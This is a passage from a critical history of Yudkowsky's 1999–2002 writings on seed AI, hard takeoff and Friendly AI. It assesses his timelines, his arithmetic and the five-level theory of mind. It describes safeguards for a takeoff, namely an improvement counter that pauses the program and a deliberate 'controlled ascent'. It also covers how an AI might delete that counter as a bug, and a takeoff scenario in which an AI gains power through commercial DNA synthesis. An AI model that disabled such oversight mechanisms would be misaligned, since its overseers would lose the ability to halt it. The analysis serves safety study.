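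He did estimate how long a superintelligence would need to develop full molecular nanotechnology. Given a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins, he thought it could do so in a couple of days, with "a couple of hours minimum, a couple of weeks maximum". This closely resembles his later estimates for a hard takeoff, but it counts from the point when the AI is already far more intelligent than people.

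The same stage explains the two stopping points in his 1999 definition of a seed AI: the limits of the available hardware and enough intelligence to build nanotechnology. If the AI reaches the limits of its computer before it can invent a better one, it stops, and the researchers keep working and try again when a significantly better supercomputer is available. If it can build nanotechnology, it can make its own hardware and no longer needs the researchers.

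### The deadlines of 2005 and 2010

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort, which he called "CRNS time", for "current rate, no Singularity". His dates were 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. For nanotechnology, he first gave even odds of arrival by 2012 and a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020. He moved the 2012 date to 2010 or earlier after news of technical advances and large investments.

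Nanotechnology, which he feared, was due about ten years before AI, which he hoped would prevent the disaster. He thought that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected armies to race for these weapons and somebody to use them. Preventing the technology seemed hopeless to him because he believed that suppression only did more damage. AI, however, was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, whereas uploading was too far behind to catch up. The target of 2010 was the latest date at which an AI would probably still be in time, and 2005 left a margin.

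The project's own schedule pointed to 2010 rather than 2005. Yudkowsky did not expect Aicore to have a substantial number of users within four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He gave the remaining stages the six years left before the 2010 deadline, without estimating how long the work would take, and declined to plan them in detail.

In case nanotechnology came first, he proposed self-sufficient space stations where some people could survive. He also proposed a "brute-force" seed AI that researchers would design in advance and run once nanotechnology had produced enormously powerful computers. He modeled it on Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining an immense number of moves. He doubted that anyone could reach human intelligence that way, but thought it worth trying.

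### How much work it would take

Yudkowsky planned for a huge amount of code, and he explained why AI researchers had not expected a mind to need so much. They had founded the field in the 1950s and 1960s, with small teams and computers weaker than a pocket calculator, and had naturally adopted theories that promised success on that scale. He also wrote that any form of thinking simple enough to put into mathematics was too simple to contribute much to intelligence, which makes a compact core unlikely. A single team would use up its money on a few algorithms and the tools to write them, so he planned to rely on open-source volunteers and on an industry that would pay for better AI because it made programming cheaper. To start, he wanted about $100,000, with $300,000 within reach so that the project could survive for three years. That would support one programmer on Flare and himself on Aicore.

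Readers noticed how much work the design left for people. In May 2000, one reader discussing the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" wrote that Yudkowsky had found "the many hard things you have to do" rather than the one simple thing that would produce AI. The reader wondered whether the theory amounted to saying that once people had written an AI by hand, getting from there to a transhuman AI would be the easy part.

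In a later note, Yudkowsky gave the job to a private team with fewer resources, replaced the whole timeline with three stages, and dropped the open-source plan. He kept the original strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now expected.

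## Hard takeoff as a planning assumption, 2001

In May 2001 Yudkowsky split "Coding a Transhuman AI" into two documents. "General Intelligence and Seed AI" kept the theory of mind and the account of self-improvement. *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute published on 15 June, grew out of a section he had added in January on how to make an AI that would benefit people and not harm them, which he called a "Friendly" AI. In *Creating Friendly AI* he asked what a designer should do about a hard takeoff, and he referred readers to the first document for his reasons to expect one.

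### When self-improvement "goes critical"

A seed AI has to understand itself before it can improve itself deliberately. In "General Intelligence and Seed AI", Yudkowsky distinguished four degrees to which a mind's model of a thing can match the thing itself. For example, an AI might model the routine that sorts its memories. At the lowest degree, parts of the model correspond to parts of the routine. At the second, the AI can predict what the routine will do. At the third, it can choose the better of two versions it is given. At the highest, it can start from a goal, such as halving the routine's running time, and plan the changes that would achieve it. A seed AI would need this highest degree, whereas Eurisko needed only to tell better rules from worse, because it varied its rules and discarded the failures.

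Yudkowsky also wanted a mind that could survive its own mistakes. He called a system "crystalline" if single symbols carry so much meaning that one error breaks it. Eurisko's components were crystalline. In a "rich" system, such as a network of biological neurons, small errors do little harm, so the system can vary and build up complexity through variation.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected uneven progress. He imagined a Eurisko-like program whose rate of improvement suddenly jumps, and he thought almost any such jump would be a false alarm. The program might improve rapidly once and then level off, much as in the bottlenecks he had described in 1998. He thought improvement would sustain itself only above a threshold of intelligence, which he compared to the critical mass of a fission bomb, and he said that a seed AI "goes critical" when it crosses that threshold.

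He wrote that the threshold depends only on how much computing power the program has and how well it rewrites its own code. He concluded that the longer people take to develop AI, the more computing power they will have when they succeed, so a takeoff can start at a lower level of intelligence and will go faster. An inefficient first version makes matters worse, because it needs a bigger computer and has more waste to remove. This reasoning gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Physicists can calculate a critical mass from the number of neutrons that each fission releases, but nobody had a comparable measurement for programs.

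### Days, weeks or hours

*Creating Friendly AI* describes a hard takeoff in its glossary as one that lasts days or hours and may end in either "strong transhumanity" or superintelligence. Yudkowsky called a mind strongly transhuman if it exceeds us by about as much as we exceed a chimpanzee, and weakly transhuman if the gap is roughly that between Einstein and the average person. Superintelligence is further beyond us than either, and its weak form is human thought at enormously higher speed.

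The slow takeoff in the planning table ends at transhumanity, but Yudkowsky did not say whether he meant the weak or the strong kind. A program that took six months to reach Einstein's ability and three more days to reach superintelligence would fit the slow case until it matched Einstein and the hard case after that.

The glossary has no entry for a soft takeoff. The Alignment Forum's later reference page *AI Takeoff* defines one as lasting years or decades, so a slow takeoff that lasted only months would not count as soft by that definition. The page says a soft takeoff may happen because the learning method demands too much of the hardware, or because the AI depends on feedback from the real world, which arrives no faster than events happen. In 2001 Yudkowsky set aside the dependence on real-world feedback for planning purposes.

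### What "conservative" means

An engineer who plans a toll bridge makes two careful guesses about traffic, in Yudkowsky's example. For the budget, the engineer assumes that half as many people as expected will cross. For the structure, the assumption is ten times as many, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks. Both guesses are conservative, because each guards against the costlier mistake. In the same way, a cautious forecaster predicts slow progress in AI, while a cautious designer of safeguards assumes fast progress. The main pairs of assumptions in *Creating Friendly AI* are these:

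| Question | Cautious forecaster | Cautious safety designer |
|---|---|---|
| How does self-improvement proceed? | Slowly, with human help or real-world work | Fast and self-directed, possibly without either |
| What can start it? | An AI near the human level | A self-modifying program without general intelligence |
| How long does the takeoff last? | Months or years, to transhumanity | Weeks or hours, to superintelligence |
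| How much power does the AI have? | It must cooperate with people | It has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Can people correct a mistake? | Yes, by pulling the plug on the first version | Not always, so the first version must have no irreparable fault |

Yudkowsky supported the designer's column with an argument about stakes. An AI that controls traffic could affect the lives of a few million drivers, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions of people. Someone who simply counted lives would therefore give a 0.1 per cent chance of the nanotechnology AI as much weight as the certainty of the traffic AI, since a thousandth of the world's six billion people is six million. He did not count lives that strictly, but he thought planners should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities.

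The argument is sound as a rule for preparation. Let *p* be the probability of a hard takeoff, *L* the loss if one comes and nobody has prepared, and *C* the extra burden of preparing. If preparation works, it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is six billion lives, a *p* of one in a thousand is enough to justify preparing. But the calculation takes *p* as given, so it gives no reason to think a hard takeoff is likely.

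It also depends on *C* being small. Yudkowsky saw that a designer can assume conditions so harsh that the problem has no solution, for example a first system so stupid that nothing its programmers taught it would last through the takeoff. He recommended overdesign mainly where it took little extra effort. Yet some of his advice would do harm if the forecast were wrong. He wanted any project in the middle of a hard takeoff to call the Friendliness adviser whom the Institute hoped to employ. Because he feared a worldwide panic, he wanted the adviser to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky himself. In a takeoff that lasted years, the same secrecy would shut out governments and researchers who had time to help.

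### From an assumption to a forecast

Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an ultrarapid takeoff because he thought it the most likely scenario, and not just because it was the conservative assumption or the one with the highest stakes. That claim about likelihood needs its own evidence, for which he pointed to "General Intelligence and Seed AI".

Yudkowsky's next paragraph weakens the distinction between planning for a hard takeoff and forecasting one. His "default" was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and reaches nanotechnology in the least time physically possible. He called its potential power over the world unavoidable, "a direct consequence of the maximum potential speed of self-improvement". A designer has good reason to plan for that maximum, but forecasting it requires a reason to expect a program to come near it.

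Nanotechnology also goes from being the designer's worst case in the planning table to being the minimum Yudkowsky expected near the end of the document. There he wrote that ultrafast minds and extremely powerful material technologies were so nearly certain to be feasible that they were "lower bounds" on the Singularity, and that nobody could state an upper bound. He had argued similarly in 1998, when he called his four-year series a "least-case argument".

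He did give a reason for expecting nanotechnology soon after transhuman intelligence. A mind that could work out how proteins fold would be able to design useful ones, order the DNA for them from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into protein. The AI would have nanotechnology as soon as the laboratories delivered. This argument supports only one step of the forecast, and it depends on the AI's designs working without rounds of trial and error. The forecaster and the designer in the table differ on whether an AI can do without real-world experiments, so the argument relies on the designer's position on a question it was supposed to help settle.

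Much of *Creating Friendly AI* does not depend on the forecast of a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since they would fail once it became smart enough, whether that took days or decades. The speed of takeoff matters mainly for safeguards that depend on people noticing what is happening.

### An alarm and a deliberate delay

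Yudkowsky thought that Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk when he first switched on Eurisko, because nobody had run a program like it. He compared this to Manhattan Project physicists considering whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million before the first test, and Edward Teller and two colleagues later wrote up the calculation that ruled it out. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had asked the corresponding question about Eurisko, and nothing in its design would have steered what happened if it had taken off.

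Yudkowsky's simplest safeguard was a counter that recorded each new or better rule, successful adjustment and discovery as an improvement. If a program that averaged 1,000 improvements a day made 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter would page the programmers, save the program and shut it down. It had to check after every improvement, because a program that fully used the fast chips of 2001 might improve a great deal in an hour.

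In a more flexible version, the programmers regularly approve the improvements made so far, and only unapproved improvements count toward the limits. The programmers could take two weeks off, since the program would normally make only about 14,000 improvements in that time. At 50,000 unapproved improvements, the program stops trying to improve itself but keeps running. Automatic learning might still add a few changes, and at 51,000 the program saves itself and shuts down.

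If the program's rate of improvement began to double every hour, it would make about 42 improvements in the first hour and 84 in the second, and would reach 50,000 after a little more than ten hours. By then it would be making about 700 a minute, and the next thousand would take less than a minute and a half. People could not respond that quickly, so the pause has to be automatic. The counter would catch this takeoff because the acceleration consists of many small steps. Yudkowsky admitted that it would miss a takeoff that showed only in the quality of the improvements, or a program that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still thought every self-improving program should have a counter, since it gave most of the benefit for little work.

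An AI that can read its own source code might delete the counter as a bug, or notice that it had been switched off for eight hours and decide that this was bad. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to have its own reason to slow down, which he called "controlled ascent". The programmers would teach it that growth without outside guidance may make a future version unFriendly. In his illustration, the value the AI put on further growth would fall from +1,000 to −100 after 50,000 unwatched improvements. Earlier improvements would keep their value, so the AI would not try to undo them. It would stop, call the programmers and wait. If growth continued to 51,000 improvements, the value would drop to −10,000 and the AI would halt entirely.

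Yudkowsky noticed that a controlled ascent, in which an AI deliberately slows its own takeoff, might help only a narrow range of AIs. An AI that could work out for itself why it should slow down would probably be Friendly enough to go through the fastest takeoff safely. The delay is useful for an AI that could not have found the reason itself but can accept it from its programmers. It also has to come early, because beyond what he called the Bayesian Boundary, the AI can predict everything its programmers would say, so asking them gives it no new information. He thought that no well-designed AI could justify waiting forever, and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

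Both safeguards depend on people installing them before the takeoff begins and on the AI starting out simple enough to leave them alone. Neither condition is secure under his own conservative assumptions, which allow that a program without general intelligence might begin to improve without limit. He conceded that nothing could guarantee the behaviour of such a program. If a transhuman mind arose from some part of it that happened to be able to run any computation, the new mind's goals might not be in the structures where the programmers had put them. He claimed only that a Friendly goal, a goal system that treats the programmers' statements as evidence about that goal, and a counter would give the AI a "nonzero chance" of getting through the takeoff.

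### The guess for 2005 to 2020

In 2001 Yudkowsky also guessed that the final stage of the Institute's seed AI would come between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He had set 2010 as a deadline in *The Plan to Singularity*, but insisted there that it was not a forecast. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he still referred to the day "when coding begins" on the Institute's own AI, so his guess allowed as little as four years for a project that had not started coding.

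No seed AI went critical between 1996 and 2008. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that the leading models can now write and refine their own software, and treats it as an open question whether this can snowball into superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, identifies a neglected quantity, the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. The 1996 series had this property because each doubling took half as long as the last. An AI that redesigned itself without human help or real-world tests, as Yudkowsky assumed for planning in 2001, would have a short generation time, but that time would not necessarily keep shrinking.

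The missed dates are evidence against his estimate of how hard it would be to build a seed AI. They do not test his forecast that takeoff would follow within hours or weeks once it was built, because nobody built one.

In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI, and self-improvement and Friendliness 10 per cent each. He was replying to Simon McClenahan, a correspondent on a mailing list, who had described Friendliness and "seediness" as separate applications that programmers would add to a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI consists of all three together.

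He gave no grounds for these figures, which are shares of effort, not time. If they are right, people have to do most of the work of reaching general intelligence before the program can do much for itself. They also imply that a general intelligence needs little more work before it can improve itself. On a project that needed a hundred programmer-years, a team would have a general intelligence after eighty, and only ten more would give it the ability to rewrite itself. A team that had left Friendliness until last would have to finish that work before those ten were up.

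## Levels of Organization in General Intelligence, written 2002 and printed 2007

On 7 April 2002, two months after guessing that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the work on a seed AI, Yudkowsky posted a draft paper on what a general intelligence consists of to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's site, he presented the paper as the Singularity Institute's attempt at the general theory of intelligence that everyone had been waiting for science to produce. Seed AI comes last, in what the draft calls Part III, and takes up fewer than twenty of the printed chapter's 113 pages. In that part, Yudkowsky assumed that somebody had already built a general intelligence and asked what might happen next.

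### A mind on five levels

Yudkowsky called his theory "deliberative general intelligence". It describes a mind as a system of specialised parts that need one another, much as the rest of the body needs the heart. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple principle behind the whole. He arranged the parts on five levels, each built on the one below:

- Code is the programs and data structures that a programmer writes. In a brain, neurons and their wiring take this place.
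- Sensory modalities are the systems that process sight, sound and other senses. Programmers can write these directly, just as genes lay down the plan of the visual cortex.
- Concepts are patterns that a mind learns from experience, stores and reuses. Someone who has learned "red" from red things can picture red grass.
- Thoughts are structures of concepts that a mind puts together for one occasion, typically as a sentence in the head.
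- Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

Yudkowsky illustrated the levels by asking his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. To produce it, his mind had to pick out the shape from the concept "triangular", turn a flat figure into a solid one, and smooth the edges because sharp glass cuts. He estimated that this took less than a second, and he noticed almost none of it. He concluded that a concept contains a great deal of hidden machinery. A program that represents a light bulb only by the word "lightbulb" and its links to other words leaves that machinery out.

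He thought this kind of omission had done AI more harm than any other mistake. As a comparison, he imagined engineers who did not know how a processor adds and tried to store every sum of two 32-bit numbers in a table. The table would need eighteen billion billion entries, whereas a processor needs only a few rules for combining digits.

Programmers write the code and modality levels, but the AI should form its own concepts, because it may be unable to alter material that came from outside. "What the AI creates, the AI can use and improve," Yudkowsky wrote. A seed AI therefore needs to form most of its own concepts before it can do much to modify its own mind.

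In his conclusion, Yudkowsky conceded that the account was "descriptive rather than constructive". He had named the functions a mind must perform but had not given a design that performs them. All his claims about seed AI in the paper depend on someone supplying that design.

### Evolution as a designer

Yudkowsky argued that human designers could build a mind in a way that natural selection could not. Mutations are random and alter genes at the lowest level. Selection tests whether the whole organism survives and reproduces, and it responds only to conditions that organisms have already met. He called this process design-and-test with an intelligence of zero. It works because it has had an enormous amount of time, but there are some designs it cannot produce however long it runs.

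Yudkowsky argued that evolution has trouble producing designs that need several changes at once, when each change is useless or harmful alone. His example is the genetic code. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter units called codons. There are 64 codons, but they stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons duplicate others. Reassigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would make new proteins possible. But that codon already appears in genes throughout the organism, and all of them would suddenly produce altered proteins. The change would be safe only if millions of other changes came with it. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes when they refactor a program, restructuring its code without changing what it does, but Yudkowsky wrote that "Evolution never refactors its code."

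Almost all of the brain evolved before anyone could deliberate, and modern humans have existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years. Yudkowsky thought that was enough time for evolution to adjust quantities but too little to build new complex organs or adapt the old ones to deliberation. He therefore expected the brain to have a vast number of small optimisations but a weak overall design. If so, the design could be improved, but it doesn't follow that programmers can find the improvements.

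Yudkowsky expected human programmers to tidy up the brain's design, but thought they should do it with "a healthy dose of anxiety". For example, people appear to have a specialised brain area for recognising faces, which a designer might think an AI could do without. Yudkowsky cited evidence from cases of brain damage that the same machinery also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

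Designers can also work in a different order from evolution, which produced very complex brains without general intelligence and added general intelligence last. Yudkowsky expected a successful AI project to begin with a complete set of primitive parts that together would make a general but "imbecilic" mind. That mind could then use whatever intelligence it had to help improve its parts. He defined a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", and he thought seed AI was new because it would be built this way.

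Yudkowsky expected an AI to give only slight help with its own development at first. A weak mind can understand only small pieces of any complicated system, including itself, so it would start by improving small components, judged by simple measures the programmers had set. This could still be useful, because people find such work boring.

### The advantages of artificial minds

Yudkowsky listed the advantages of humans before the possible advantages of an AI. He wrote that humans had about 10^14 synapses working in parallel, far more raw computing power than any machine of the time, and a long history as "proven software". He also warned that an AI would not automatically inherit the strengths of the computer it ran on, since an AI is no more a computer program than a person is a cell. He presented the AI's advantages as those of "minds-in-general" and treated whether any particular project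 could achieve them as a separate question.

The advantage most relevant to self-improvement is a sense for code, which Yudkowsky had called a "codic cortex" in 1998 and now called a codic modality. With it, an AI would perceive four kinds of code: a simplified teaching language, any languages the AI used internally, the language of its own source code, and the machine code of its hardware. Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI might program better than people while its general intelligence was still "relatively primitive". Two years earlier, in reply to Finney, he had called a codic cortex helpless without the higher layers that form concepts. Both statements can be true only if primitive concepts are enough, and he gave no evidence that they are.

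An AI could also take steps in sequence much faster than a brain. Yudkowsky put the limit for neurons at about 200 signals a second, so nothing a person does in one second can involve more than 200 steps in a row, while chips already took billions. This alone would not let an AI think millions of times faster, because a single processor must do one after another what synapses do all at once. If one signal at one synapse counts as one operation, as he assumed, a brain running at its full rate performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second, which would take a processor doing a billion a second about 230 days. He therefore claimed the speed advantage mainly for simple, routine thinking, and for the AI's full intelligence only if it had enough hardware or very efficient code.

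Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science and neuroscience, commented on Yudkowsky's draft the day after it appeared. He thought 200 signals a second was probably the median rate for neurons, since some reach about 1,000. He also said thinking is parallel at every level, with only a few bottlenecks such as speech. The higher rate would shrink a speed gap in the millions by a factor of five, which hardly affects the argument. His point about parallelism is more serious, because the less a kind of thinking depends on long chains of steps, the less a machine gains by taking each step quickly.

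An AI also has the advantage that its hardware can be expanded. A brain has a fixed maximum size and loses neurons with age, but people can move a program to a bigger computer. Yudkowsky noted that a project with an impressive result might attract the money for a machine hundreds of times larger. A machine 256 times larger is equivalent to eight doublings, or twelve years at eighteen months per doubling. An AI could therefore make a sudden jump without having improved itself, though whoever paid for the machine would make that decision.

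Yudkowsky called the merging of minds "agglomerativity". AIs might exchange thoughts, memories and skills directly, whereas people have to put them into words, and a project might prefer to run one large mind on all its hardware. He argued that people cooperate because nobody can build one big human. Six humans, he wrote, have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. This comparison shows that a better brain can be worth more than several lesser ones, but not that pooling hardware would have the same effect, because chimpanzee and human brains differ in more than size.

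Other items on the list concern a mind's access to its own workings. People can't observe how they form a concept or store a memory, let alone adjust individual neurons, but an AI might do both. It might also insert ordinary computation into the middle of a thought, the combination Yudkowsky had imagined for Kasparov in 1998. And it would be free of drives that suited our ancestors but now work against us. If people could edit their own code, he wrote, they would eat "Hershey's lettuce bars" and turn down their boredom when doing their taxes.

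### Five million years and 3.9 years

To show how quickly hardware grows, Yudkowsky compared it with the evolution of the human brain. Over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, brain size tripled relative to body size. The prefrontal area also doubled relative to what a primate brain of our size would normally have, making a sixfold increase in prefrontal capacity. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a sixfold increase takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58, doublings, which is about 3.9 years.

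The arithmetic is right, but it compares two growth factors without accounting for their starting levels. Yudkowsky estimated that a human had millions or hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a 2002 personal computer. After a sixfold improvement, a computer that had been twenty million times weaker than a brain would still be more than three million times weaker. At the same pace, a machine of the same price would need about 24 doublings, or 36 years, to close the whole gap.

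A brain that grows sixfold over five million years also changes its wiring, whereas a word processor moved to a machine six times as powerful is still the same program. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote "granted that intelligence is more software than hardware", but his example gives no way to measure how much the software contributed. For an AI with the general design of a human mind and the capacity of *Australopithecus*, this evolutionary history would suggest that a modest increase in hardware could matter a great deal.

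The comparison also treats computing power as a single quantity. Earlier in the paper, Yudkowsky pointed out that the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was growing much more slowly than their speed, and increasingly limited computers' performance. Brains don't have this problem, because the same neurons store and process information. An AI that constantly had to search large memories might therefore wait longer than 3.9 years for a sixfold gain in useful speed.

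The 3.9 years are the time human industry would need, without help from AI, to make computers six times as powerful for the same money. They are not an estimate of how long a takeoff would last. The figure is close to the four years in the 1996 essay only by coincidence.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divided any self-improving process into an improver and a content base, the stock of things the improver works on. He used this division to distinguish rapid progress in AI from the accelerating growth of human knowledge, which forecasters of such progress often cite but which he thought was a different kind of process.

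In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly the same while the content grows. Yudkowsky's main example is human culture. The brain has changed little since modern humans appeared, but each piece of knowledge makes others easier to acquire, so knowledge grows faster and faster. The evolution of our ancestors was also weak self-improvement, because natural selection itself did not improve. Each new adaptation for intelligence or language made further adaptations possible and increased the selection pressure for them.

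In strong self-improvement, better content also makes the improver more intelligent. A seed AI that improves its memory can become a better programmer and use its new skill to improve its memory again. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that worked like this.

Yudkowsky answered the objection that a mind cannot improve itself because the idea is circular. He argued that a high-level ability, such as programming, can improve a low-level component, such as a routine for finding memories. The programming skill depends on the routine, but the routine can run without the skill, so the AI can rewrite the routine as it would any other software.

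How far one improvement spreads depends on how much of its own system the AI has already worked on. Yudkowsky used the term "self-encapsulation" for the process by which the AI becomes a cause of its own components. If the AI has rewritten two of its hundred components and its programmers then make it more intelligent, it can improve those two again, but this second improvement will be small compared with the programmers' and may not lead to a third.

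Yudkowsky warned against using human progress to predict the speed of a seed AI. Knowledge has grown exponentially, doubling in about the same time whatever its size, because human intelligence was already powerful when that growth began. A seed AI begins with a very weak improver, so its early progress may be slower than exponential, but the improver may later become far more powerful than a human brain and progress may then be faster than exponential. He concluded that the history of culture sets neither a minimum speed for the early stages nor a maximum for the later ones.

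He gave no equations, but a simple one makes the warning precise. Suppose the content, *K*, grows at a rate of *k* × *K*, where *k* depends on the improver's skill and the difficulty of the remaining improvements. If *k* is constant, as in weak self-improvement, *K* doubles in equal periods. If *k* rises in proportion to *K*, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the series of 1996. If improvements become harder so quickly that *k* is inversely proportional to *K*, then *K* grows by the same amount every year and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A seed AI could follow any of these courses, or one after another.

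In 1998 Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Hanson, mainly against people who expected AI to develop slowly. In 2002 he also applied it to people who expected AI to develop quickly.

### "Not a cheap way to achieve AI"

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a simple program could make itself intelligent and so spare developers the need for a theory of mind. He wrote that they could not rely on exponential growth "from an unintelligent core". In his view, recursive self-improvement follows once somebody has a seed AI, and is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In the early stages, the programmers would do nearly all the work.

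The book containing the chapter also has two by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One describes his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has found a proof that the rewrite will help. Unlike the AI proposed in "Levels of Organization", it needs no senses, concepts or other human-like parts to begin with, only a formal description of itself and its task and a method of searching for proofs. Schmidhuber proved that such rewrites are optimal in a defined sense, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find a useful proof in a reasonable time.

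Later writers have used "recursive self-improvement" more broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to everything from projects in which people still do almost all the work to projects in which AI does most of it. In 2002 Yudkowsky expected "true" recursive self-improvement to appear only after an AI had substantial general intelligence and understood its own design. A project could therefore count in the wider sense and still be years from the process he was writing about, or never reach it.

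### The epochs of a seed AI

Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement might begin to matter fairly early in an AI's development without having strong effects. To describe this precisely he proposed four separate scales, each divided into epochs, and an AI could be further along on one than on another. One scale measures how well the AI understands code:

1. It can change code without changing the method. A compiler does this when it replaces a multiplication by two with a faster instruction.
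2. It can exchange one method for another because it knows what the code is for. A stack is a store from which a program always takes the newest item first. Programmers can build one as a row of memory cells or as a chain of linked items, and the AI would see that both do the same job. Yudkowsky thought that no AI of the time could work this out by itself.
3. It can connect a simple measure of its own thinking to a particular algorithm. If concepts come to mind too slowly, it can find the routine responsible, then invent and test a replacement. The replacement may well be worse.
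4. It has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system and can trace that concept down through its thought processes to the source code. It might notice that it keeps returning to failed lines of reasoning, devise a process to prevent this, and fit the process into the rest of its mind.

Another scale measures whether improvement keeps going:

1. The AI has a fixed set of routines and soon exhausts them, as an optimising compiler does.
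2. It searches for improvements as a chess program searches for moves. More computing power finds more of them, but at a rapidly rising cost. If each improvement took ten times as much computing as the one before, a machine a thousand times as powerful would find only three more.
3. It always has more possible improvements in view than it has made, though they may be minor. It might still be tuning its memory when the programmers give it a better way of forming concepts, and a new set of possibilities appears. Only the programmers' changes have this effect.
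4. Some of its own changes make it smart enough to see improvements of a kind it could not see before. An AI that invented the better way of forming concepts for itself would have reached this epoch.

The remaining scale for self-improvement compares the AI's contribution with that of its programmers:

1. A programmer working with the AI achieves no more than one with an ordinary compiler.
2. The AI improves a handful of its components, such as the routine that sorts its memories. Its programmers can use this as a measure of progress, but it doesn't noticeably speed up the project.
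3. It does a significant part of the work, perhaps all the routine tuning, and may no longer be able to run without its own programming skill. Almost all the creative ideas still come from people. Yudkowsky called this "strongly" programmer-dominated development.
4. The AI's improvements are now of the same kind as the programmers', who still achieve more because they are more skilled or have more time to think. An AI might design as well as any one of its programmers and still contribute little because there are fifty of them, or because it thinks slowly. He called this "weakly" programmer-dominated.

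He also ranked AIs by overall intelligence in three epochs. Tool-level AI does what its programmers specify, or learns in a single field by a method they have chosen. Prehuman AI has some of the parts and behaviour of a mind. For example, Yudkowsky wrote that a toaster oven is not a "prehuman chef", but a general kitchen robot might be one. Infrahuman AI has the same basic character as human intelligence but is much weaker overall, though it may excel in a few fields. He suggested testing for infrahuman AI by asking whether people who talk to it recognise a mind at the other end.

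The separate scales help with a problem in the earlier texts, which date a takeoff from "human equivalence" as though an AI would reach it in everything at once. But Yudkowsky didn't say how long any epoch would last or how much work separates one from the next, so nobody could use the scales to predict when a project would enter a new epoch.

### Why the lists stop short of human ability

All the scales end before the events that matter most to a forecast of takeoff. The scale comparing the AI with its programmers stops while the programmers still contribute more. Yudkowsky pointed out that the obvious next epochs are those in which the AI's contribution equals and then exceeds theirs. The scale for sustained improvement omits what he called open-ended self-improvement, in which an AI that has used up all the improvements it can see has become intelligent enough to see the next set, and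 progress continues without human programmers. The scale for intelligence has no entry for human-equivalent AI or anything beyond it.

Yudkowsky left these epochs out because the subject was "generally considered taboo within the field of AI". Researchers had too often claimed human equivalence and fallen short. As a result, even those willing to discuss general intelligence wanted to achieve it before talking about human level, and they refused to talk about anything higher. He had written the chapter for a book with these readers in mind, and he told those "averse to advance discussion of sophisticated AI" that they could treat the epochs as a classification of possible minds.

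He didn't think an AI would have to pass through the lists in step before it could outdo its programmers at anything. Compilers already produced better machine code than people for most purposes, although they understood nothing, because they could apply far more effort to each line. A more advanced AI might apply the same effort to higher levels of its design. He thought it "the height of biological chauvinism" to suppose that people could build an AI as intelligent as themselves that could never learn to improve its own code.

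All this assumes that general intelligence is possible in a machine. Yudkowsky allowed that some barrier might prevent human designers from achieving what 750 megabytes of DNA can specify, in which case a would-be seed AI would never be more than an optimising compiler.

### Passing through the human level

After explaining the taboo, Yudkowsky broke it in the next few pages. He observed that evolutionary psychologists, unlike AI researchers, avoid treating humans as the best or final product of evolution. On their view, we find human-level intelligence around us because our species was the first to reach the minimum needed for rapid cultural growth, and so the first able to ask about it. That minimum need not be near a limit. Yudkowsky thought that if intelligence has a limit, it would be an "astonishing coincidence" if it fell exactly at the human level. For an AI to reach that level and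 stay there, every route to further improvement would have to close at the same point.

He added that an AI was unlikely to match people evenly across abilities. Its hardware and strengths would be different, so it might program better than anyone and still understand a conversation badly. He concluded that infrahuman and transhuman AI were both plausible as lasting states, but human-equivalent AI was not. In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) gave a related reason for preferring that term to "human-level intelligence". They argued that human abilities vary so much from one task to another that the human level is very hard to define for a machine with a different kind of mind.

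The argument from coincidence is persuasive against a permanent halt at the human level, but much weaker against a slow passage through it. If the best human programmers are ten times as productive as the weakest, an AI that becomes 5 per cent more productive each month takes almost four years to cross the human range, even though it never stops and nothing about that range is special. The human level might also not be a coincidence, because people design the early AI, and their help could run out at about the point where the AI's ideas became better than theirs. Progress beyond that point would depend on the AI alone and might not be as fast.

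Yudkowsky's wording also changes over the course of the argument. He wrote that there were "no current grounds" for expecting an AI to spend an extended period in the human range, but there were equally no grounds for expecting a short one. He also called human-equivalent AI implausible as a lasting state, which is a positive claim and needs more support than a claim about missing evidence.

### Whether the paper gives a duration

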